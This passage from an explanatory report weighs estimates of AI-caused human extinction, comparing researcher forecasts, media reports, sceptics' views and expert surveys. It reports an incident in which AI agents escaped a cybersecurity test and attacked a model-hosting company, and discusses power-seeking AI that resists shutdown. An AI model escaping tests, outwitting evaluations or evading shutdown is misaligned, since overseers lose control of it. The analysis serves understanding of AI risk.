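In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Increasing each of the first five figures by only 15%, for example from 40% to 46%, is enough to double the overall estimate.

Carlsmith's argument relies much less on runaway self-improvement than the scenario does, so evidence against a rapid acceleration only partly weakens it. Coding agents mostly affect his first two claims. If we treat both as certain, his estimate rises from 5% to about 10%. Anyone whose estimate is far above 10% must also be more pessimistic than he was in 2021 about safety, or about people's ability to respond once things go wrong.

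Multiplying probabilities in this way can understate the risk. Suppose that three things must go wrong, and that we don't know whether making AI safe is hard or easy. If it is hard, each has a 90% chance of going wrong, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. If the two cases are equally likely, each failure has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%, because one failure suggests that we are in the hard case, where the others are likely too. Carlsmith's method avoids this error in principle, since each of his figures assumes that the earlier claims are true. But he warns that people find it hard to imagine fully what they would believe if those claims were true, so they may still set the later figures too low.

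The number of steps also affects the final probability. People rarely give any claim a probability above 95%, and ten steps at 95% multiply to only about 60%. An author can therefore make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. But using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen.

A catastrophe could also happen in ways the six claims leave out. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, counting only those where AI seeks power. People using AI to make a biological weapon would be a separate risk. Three independent routes to catastrophe with a 5% chance each would give a combined risk of about 14%.

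A more basic objection is that every factor is a guess. Lowering each of Carlsmith's first five figures by ten percentage points gives a result of 2%, and raising each by ten points gives 12%. Nobody can measure probabilities like these to within ten points. Carlsmith calls his estimates unstable and says readers should treat them as very tentative. He adds that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, which may have influenced him.

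Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that such figures have no real foundation. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but for AI catastrophe there are no past cases and no precise model. The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war has much the same problem, and that governments still have to weigh the risk. Two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

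The reply gives a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but no reason to trust the 5% estimate. The separate factors are more useful than the total because they show where people disagree. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's other numbers but puts the probability that safe systems are hard to build at 5% instead of 40% gets an overall risk of 0.6%. The two should then argue about how hard it is to make AI safe rather than how soon it will write all the code.

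## Who expects a catastrophe by about 2030, and what exactly do they claim?

Carlsmith's estimate covered the years to 2070. Since the summer of 2026, many people have warned of a catastrophe much sooner, but few have given a probability for a date near 2030. The clearest exception is Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, named a period but no probability. So did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives a probability but no date.

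| Speaker | What happens | By when | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, February 2024 | Humanity ends | "More like five years than 50 years" | None given | None stated |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could" | None stated |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | Over 10% | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | None stated |
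| Nate Soares, undated interview | Humans are gone | Ten years | Over 50% | None stated |
| Alex Turner, October 2026 | Extinction, or the derailment of civilisation | Ten years | One in three | Depends on "what we do next" |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies | No date | About 50% | Depends on what people do in the next two to ten years |
| Jurkovic, November 2026 | AI destroys or disempowers humanity | End of 2030 | About 50% | No substantial, deliberate slowdown |

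### A resignation and the replies to it

Jacob Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes posts on X in which he says the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. His claim is about other people's beliefs, and "could" fits any probability above zero. Most people would take the end of the decade to mean December 2029, though some count to the end of 2030. Coxon also told the Wall Street Journal that in the aggressive scenarios, things are "out of control already" by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. That date refers to losing control of AI, which could happen well before anyone dies.

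Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what its developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and added a probability estimate. He stressed that the risk from present models is low. He fears that recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align one. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen "in the next few years", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The three researchers gave different deadlines, and only Hubinger gave a probability.

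In a BBC interview that week, Hinton agreed that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not unreasonable, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He accepted the number as plausible, which is a weaker claim than offering it as his best estimate.

The summer's incidents help explain why so many people spoke at once. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test worked and outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The Korea Times' *Gambling with our lives* reports that more than 1,000 people in the industry called for a coordinated slowdown at the end of July, and that OpenAI halted training of its latest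 models for two weeks in August. In its August risk assessment, Anthropic still rated the danger from its models as low, but it was less confident than before and saw early signs that research was accelerating.

People who already feared losing control of AI could now point to an actual incident. Coxon called the attack a warning shot and thought that agreements between American companies to slow down had become more viable because of it. Some researchers may have spoken up because they now had a better chance of changing something.

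But most of the figures were familiar. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that Hinton, Musk and Amodei had given similar ones before. The audience was new, since Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days (Fortune, 2026). Because the figures had changed so little, the many statements are weak evidence that researchers as a group have become more pessimistic. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, does seem to have changed his mind. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He gave no number, but wrote that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" if that happened.

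### Ten years, or no date

Yudkowsky told the Guardian in February 2024 that, if forced to put probabilities on things, he would say humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than 50, and that it could be two years or ten. Five years from the interview is February 2029. The two-year date has passed, but he had only said it was possible. Reports that quote his estimate may also make it sound more exact than it is. A year earlier, he had written in TIME that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when".

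Yudkowsky is much surer about the outcome than the date. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argue that a superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Their claim, like the title, is conditional, and they would not predict these deaths if governments prevented anyone from building such an AI.

Soares has been more specific about time. Asked whether humans might be gone in ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point", Business Today reports. He told The Spectator that someone born today is probably more likely to be killed by AI than to finish high school. Nearly nine in ten American children finish high school, so if AI has to kill the child before then, the comparison requires a risk of about 47% over 18 years. That is a much weaker claim than a risk above 50% over ten years.

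Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, has given several estimates of the risk from AI. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* presents the figure from his talk at NDTV's conference as the chance that AI will kill humanity. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* says the same figure covers extinction or a "catastrophic derailment of civilisation", and that he called it an intuitive assessment, not the output of a model. The title of a podcast debate from some months earlier, Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, gives a lower figure. Both estimates are so informal that the difference between them probably means very little. In the debate, Turner recalled that in late 2021 he had put the chance of doom at 80% to 85% if anyone developed AGI. He has since become more optimistic about alignment research, though not about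 how companies use it.

Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine whether everyone dies, but he gave no date for the deaths. They could come years after the decisive actions, as in *AI 2027*, where the fatal decision comes nearly three years before the killing. Irving also wrote that he wasn't claiming precision, and that he chose 50% because several basic disputes about AI remain open. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gives no date for what he considers a "ridiculously high" risk of at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

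### The coin toss

Jurkovic published his forecast on X on Thanksgiving, as a letter to his family. He gives humanity roughly coin-toss odds of being "destroyed or disempowered" by the end of 2030 unless there is "a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development" (Faisal, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*).

Both qualifications lower the chance that everyone is dead by 2031. People could be disempowered but alive, and the 50% applies only if nobody slows development substantially. Someone who gave such a slowdown a 40% chance, and thought it would cut the risk to 10%, would arrive at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34% overall. (Those inputs are invented. Jurkovic's letter was a plea for the slowdown, so he presumably thinks it would help.)

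He also gave a 5% to 20% chance that people won't be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. Of these forecasts, this one has the earliest deadline that comes with a probability.

### From ten years to four

To compare a ten-year forecast with one for 2030, the simplest method is to assume that the risk is the same every year. A probability *P* over *T* years then becomes

1 − (1 − *P*)^(*t*/*T*)

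over *t* years. From Hubinger's post to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years, so his 10% becomes 1 − 0.9^0.43, or 4.4%. If the decade ends in December 2029, it becomes 3.4%. The table counts from September 2026 for everyone except Jurkovic, whose forecast starts in November.

| Forecast | By the end of 2030 | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger (over 10%) | 4.4% | 10% (stated) |
| Turner | 16% | 33% (stated) |
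| Soares (over 50%) | 26% | 50% (stated) |
| Jurkovic | 50% (stated) | 82% |

On this assumption, Jurkovic's figure for 2030 is about 11 times Hubinger's, partly because it covers a broader event and is conditional.

In December 2024 Hinton put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20% over 30 years. Assuming a constant rate, the same formula converts that to 3.5% to 7% over ten years, so the 10% he accepted in September was higher than his earlier estimate implied.

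But none of these speakers has reason to believe the risk is constant. Hubinger thinks today's models pose little danger, so nearly all of his 10% must come from systems that don't exist yet. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by September 2036, and a 20% chance of killing everyone soon after. The risk over the decade is then 10%. The risk by the end of 2030 would be 2% if superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving by then, and 8% if it has a 40% chance. Hubinger's ten-year figure is compatible with both, and he hasn't said which is closer to his view.

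Jurkovic's two forecasts imply that he expects the annual risk to rise. At a constant rate, a 50% chance by the end of 2030 would mean a 17% chance by the end of 2027, close to the top of his range. If the chance by the end of 2027 is 10% instead, the risk is about 9% a year until then and about 18% a year afterwards. The comparison is rough, since missing the holidays might not require the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

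The risk could also fall. If Irving is right that the next two to ten years decide the outcome, a world that gets through them safely should be much less dangerous afterwards. By contrast, a constant risk of 10% per decade adds up to 65% over a century.

### How reports changed the forecasts

Two days after Coxon's post, Chen (2026) published *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. The headline combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline into a forecast that neither man had made, although the summary below it attributes both statements correctly. *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), an Irish Times column about whether to pay into a pension, puts the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent". Spreading Hubinger's 10% evenly over the decade would put those odds at about 96%.

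Other reports misattributed claims or changed what they predicted. The summary above the Korea Times article credits Hubinger's personal estimate to Anthropic, which had published no such figure, and wrongly attributes to Coxon the belief that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The AFP article underneath gets both right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes all three Anthropic researchers as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", though Hubinger's period runs to 2036. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* extends Coxon's period by almost seven years.

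Jurkovic was forecasting what happens if governments and companies do nothing, but Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) leaves out that condition.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has two endings, and in one of them AI kills humanity in mid-2030. The mistaken claim that it predicts the end of humanity in April 2027 combines the month of publication with the year in the title. When the scenario came out, Fortune (2025) correctly described it as predicting that AI would surpass human intelligence in 2027.

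### What the sceptics deny

Yann LeCun expects machines to become smarter than people eventually, but argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate and that engineers can build obedience into a machine's goals. He also rejects the near dates, because he has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." A table on Sizzltek wiki, copied from Wikipedia, puts his probability below 0.01%, less than a thousandth of Hubinger's. LeCun's point about domination doesn't fully answer Carlsmith, who describes an AI that seeks power because power is useful for other goals. The dispute is about whether engineers can reliably set an AI's goals.

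Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, also questions the mechanism. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he asked people who feared extinction how it would happen and found their answers vague. He also tried to make GPT-4 kill everyone. He gave it a fake function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that humans cause most of them. GPT-4 proposed a publicity campaign. The test was a fair reply to claims that any AI with a badly chosen goal would turn on people, but it covered only one 2023 model that could do very little by itself. The attack on Hugging Face makes the comparison with Mars look dated, though it doesn't show that AI could kill everyone.

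Gary Marcus mainly disputes the predicted dates, because he thinks current methods are too unreliable to produce AGI soon. He criticised the timeline in *AI 2027* for that reason. He also considers extinction unlikely, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, but he takes lesser catastrophes seriously. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky did not sign it, because he thought its demands were too weak.

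Some people in the industry accept the risk but refuse to quantify it. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that the probability is "not zero" and that anything more specific would be a guess. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has asked for a more rational and grounded discussion. *Nvidia CEO Promises Not to Kill Everybody Before 2030* (Tangermann, 2026) presents his remarks as a promise. Nvidia sells AI chips, so a promise from its chief executive is not a strong argument against a catastrophe by 2030.

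The political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned Coxon's credentials instead. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces his reply, which expressed surprise that Coxon could be so definitive "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had three years' experience at the two companies, which is long enough to learn what colleagues fear but doesn't qualify him to say whether they are right.

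### Are the warnings marketing?

Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public when Coxon and Hubinger posted, and some people saw Hubinger's post as deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Mladina's *Prazne obljube pogube* (2026) argues that the warnings repeat worn-out phrases and that technology magnates who propose a slowdown are not acting out of altruism. Ng said in 2023 that large companies were spreading fear of extinction to win regulations that would hurt smaller competitors.

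The charge is weak if it means that the speakers don't believe what they say. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence long before companies sold chatbots. Soares says he has not paid into his retirement account for about a decade. Coxon and Turner had left the companies they criticised. Critics may still gain from speaking out, and Big Technology points to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups, but those benefits go to the critics rather than the companies. Mary Phuong, who still works at Google DeepMind, says listeners should "absolutely" distrust her because the lab pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*.

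Phuong, Nanda and Irving appear in a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. SMARTmania reports that Palisade admits its interviewees are not representative. Palisade found them through its own contacts, safety teams are overrepresented, and it has so far released 12 of 22 interviews. The series could therefore give viewers a wrong idea of what most researchers think, even if everyone in it is sincere.

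It is harder to tell whether the companies profit from these warnings. Few companies would try to sell a product by saying that they have no plan for controlling the next one. Big Technology argues that the warnings would be a massive failure as marketing, because they have already led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which threaten the growth the companies need to justify their valuations.

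Anthropic's lobbying also suggests that its interests differ from those of its worried employees. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin reports that the company quietly circulated a draft federal law that would make it very hard for the government to halt the training of a dangerous model. It would have to convince a court that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin, a critic of the draft, thinks it is unclear whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would be enough to get an order.

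## What do surveys say about the probability of extinction?

The researchers who warned of extinction in 2026 chose to speak up, so they may be unusually worried. Surveys include people who would never post about the subject. In the largest surveys, the typical AI researcher gives a 5% to 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad, with no deadline. The typical superforecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1%, while leaders in AI safety put the chance of a more broadly defined outcome at about 25%. These groups disagree, but they also answered different questions.

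### Published AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It invites people who recently published at leading conferences and asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no time limit and includes futures in which people survive but have lost control.

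*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts asked only some of them the general question. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

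The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. The median estimate had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

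The median doubled while the mean rose by two points, so "researchers' fears have doubled" would be a poor summary. The median can jump like this because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose 52 out of 100 researchers answer 5% or less and the other 48 answer 10% or more, so that the median is 5%. If three people switch from 5% to 10%, the median rises to 10%, but the mean rises by 0.15 points. The real change was probably larger than in this example, since the share giving at least 10% in 2023 was between 38% and 51%, depending on the version of the question.

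In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% (about a third of all respondents) still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Researchers also disagree on what to do about the risk. In the 2024 round, 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster than it was, and another 34% if it developed more slowly. More of them were seriously concerned about false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%). Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else, but these results suggest that some respondents may not mean the number literally.

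These are the most recent results from a large survey of AI researchers, but they are already old. Respondents answered two months before Anthropic released Claude Code and a year and a half before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts gives different versions of its questions to randomly chosen groups. The answers differ most on when machines will outperform people at everything. One group estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when machines could do this for every *occupation*. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

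The two dates seem incompatible. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it should not take another 69 years before they can do every occupation. The gap also appears in other rounds of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 round, gives forecasts of 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. In the 2024 round, the forecasts were 2042 and 2098.

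Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they mention two differences between the question about tasks and the one about occupations. Before the question about all occupations, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a particularly difficult job may have led them to give later dates. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

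Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Some people stated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while others stated the chance after a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* included three versions of the extinction question, one of which set a deadline of 100 years. The median answer to that version was 5%, the same as with no deadline, and the mean was slightly lower, at 14.4%. Researchers either think nearly all the risk falls within a century or paid little attention to the deadline.

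The third version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. This probability can't be higher than the general one, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity. But psychologists have often found that people judge an outcome more likely when a named cause makes it easier to imagine. The effect here was as large as the change in the general question's median between 2023 and 2024.

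An older survey shows the same sensitivity to wording. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 2% to human-level AI having an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction. The figure may be low because researchers were less worried in 2019, or because the question also offered four other outcomes, ranging up to "extremely good".

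### Who answers

The response rate has fallen with each published round for which it is known, from 21% in 2016 to about 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. This would bias the results if the people who answered had different views from those who didn't. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023, but they could only compare groups by characteristics they could look up, which don't include fear of AI.

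A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a researcher who puts the risk at 10% or more is twice as likely to answer the survey as one who doesn't. If a share *w* of all researchers are that worried, their share of the answers is

2*w* / (1 + *w*)

This equals the 51% found in 2024 if *w* is 34%. The true median would then be below 10%, but about a third of the field would still give at least 10%. A low response rate could therefore exaggerate the typical answer even if a substantial minority of researchers are worried.

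The bias could also go the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field, since they are more likely to join it. Researchers at the leading companies are also probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

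Self-selection is much stronger in some other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event whose audience answered nearly the same question that the researchers had answered in 2023. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. Some of the difference may be due to the question's extra wording, its use of ranges instead of a blank space, and improvements in AI since 2023, but people who go to an event about AI and extinction are also likely to be worried about it already.

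A survey from February 2026 has a similar problem. Its 59 respondents were attending an invitation-only summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, and had agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave at least 70%. One attendee objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, so it wasn't surprising that they agreed.

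The leaders also interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still largely shaped it. The question wasn't limited to AI, and one person was mostly thinking of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

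Smaller surveys mostly add examples of disagreement. A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk by 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University gave 60% to 80%, while others called the risk low or refused to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. In a poll of the general public in six Western countries for Politico, more than half of adults in each country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Respondents could have meant very different probabilities by "moderate", such as 2% or 40%.

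### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring people's forecasts closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats. Participants first made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams that eventually mixed the two groups. Organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as forecasts.

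By the end of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so a future in which people survived but lost control to AI didn't count.

Individuals differed much more than the groups' medians did. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the groups.

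The gap might exist because superforecasters know too little about AI, or because AI experts are too attached to a dramatic view of their own field. The tournament can't show which explanation is right. Results on its short-term questions haven't settled the matter either, because neither group has been clearly more accurate.

### Looking for questions that would change people's minds

In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group whose members disagreed more strongly. For eight weeks it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly experts, and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

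At the end, the concerned group's median was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' median of 0.12%. Both medians had hardly changed. The participants had come to understand each other's arguments better, so a simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. Each person estimated the chance that an event would happen by 2030, and how likely they would think the catastrophe was if it did or didn't. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

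Probability theory helps explain why good cruxes are so rare. If someone's estimates are consistent, then

P(catastrophe if the event happens) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(event)

A sceptic who gives catastrophe 0.12% and the event 10% can't go above 1.2% after seeing it happen. To move that sceptic all the way to 20%, the event would need to have a probability of 0.6% or less in the sceptic's own view. So nothing that a sceptic already expects could make them agree with the concerned group. They would have to see something that they now consider almost impossible. (In practice, people can also decide that their original estimates were wrong, which the formula doesn't cover.)

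The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. When the institute asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Many of the sceptics therefore think AI could do serious harm, but they expect its development to take longer and to leave people more time to respond, and they think killing everyone is very hard.

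### The few forecasts for 2030

AI Impacts' general question has no deadline, and most of the others end in 2050 or 2100, but the tournament also included earlier dates. The median AI expert put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at 0.02%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.0001%, or one in a million.

If the experts' 3% risk by 2100 were spread evenly over the years, the risk by 2030 would be about 0.3%. That is about 15 times their actual forecast for 2030, so they clearly expected most of the danger to come later. But they made these forecasts before ChatGPT was released, and many have presumably changed their minds about what AI can do by 2030.

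*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports newer forecasts for 2030, made by 272 experts in late 2025. They rated 24 risks from AI in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing their peers' reasoning. If development continued as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Even with practical measures to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10%, including the risk from weapons and cyberattacks and the risk of inequality and unemployment.

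These results provide almost no evidence about extinction, although they sound far more alarming than the tournament's. In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage, and a series of expensive cyberattacks could meet this definition without killing anyone.

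In October 2026, the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found it very plausible and another 33% somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, and respondents could believe that AI will pose a major risk by 2031 and still expect humanity to survive.

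In spring 2026, LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. This is far short of extinction. Bloomberg, in an article published in Greek on Insider.gr, calls LEAP the best attempt at such forecasts that it knows of. It concludes that AI will probably not kill us all but that the odds are worryingly high.

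### What AI systems answer

In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, the project in which AI systems forecast disasters of various sizes, the AI forecasters give less than a 0.5% chance that AI will cause roughly a billion deaths by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 0.35% chance to nearly the same event, AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, and superforecasters gave it 0.01%. The AI forecasters' limit is consistent with the human experts' estimate from four years earlier.

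Extinction would kill more than a billion people, so the AI forecasters' probability of extinction by 2030 must also be below 0.5%. Spreading Evan Hubinger's ten-year forecast evenly across the ten years gives 4.4% by 2030, nearly nine times that limit.

Language models give a much higher probability when the question has no date. Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

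This agreement is weaker evidence than 241 independent opinions would be, because the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included earlier surveys. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk also found that more expensive models gave higher probabilities, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. That could mean that more capable models give higher estimates, but price is only a rough guide to ability, and the companies that make expensive models may train them differently.

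### Which results can be compared?

The table lists medians unless otherwise noted. Only AI Impacts' surveys have a meaningful response rate, because the other surveys' organisers mostly chose or invited particular people.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers (about 15% responded) | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
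| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers (10% responded) | The same | None | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| The same | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned and sceptical groups, 2023 | 11 concerned participants | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| The same | 11 sceptics | The same | 2100 | 0.12% |
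| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 experts | Catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook, 2026 | AI systems | AI causes about a billion deaths | 2030 | Under 0.5% |

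The two AI Impacts rows are comparable because they use the same question and researchers from the same six publication venues. The two tournament rows are also comparable, as are the rows for the concerned and sceptical groups. The tournament and the 2023 groups have the same deadline and similar definitions, but the institute chose the 2023 participants because they disagreed so strongly. The medians of these two opposing groups therefore can't be averaged into an expert view.

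The researchers' 10% isn't directly comparable with the tournament experts' 3%, because the 10% covers disempowerment and has no deadline. Both differences should raise the researchers' figure even if the two groups had identical beliefs. The safety leaders' 25% covers disempowerment too, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3% either. How much of each gap comes from the wording is unknown, because nobody has put all of these questions to the same people.

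Only the tournament asked people for the probability of extinction itself by 2030, and it did so in 2022. The figures of 5%, 10% and 25% from these surveys are not for 2030, even if a headline adds that date.

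## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction by 2030, but some of the people who make such forecasts have also predicted AI's test scores, medals and revenue, and the dates for many of those predictions have passed. Panels of forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Individuals who made famous predictions, especially about jobs, have more often overestimated AI.

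### The tournament of 2022

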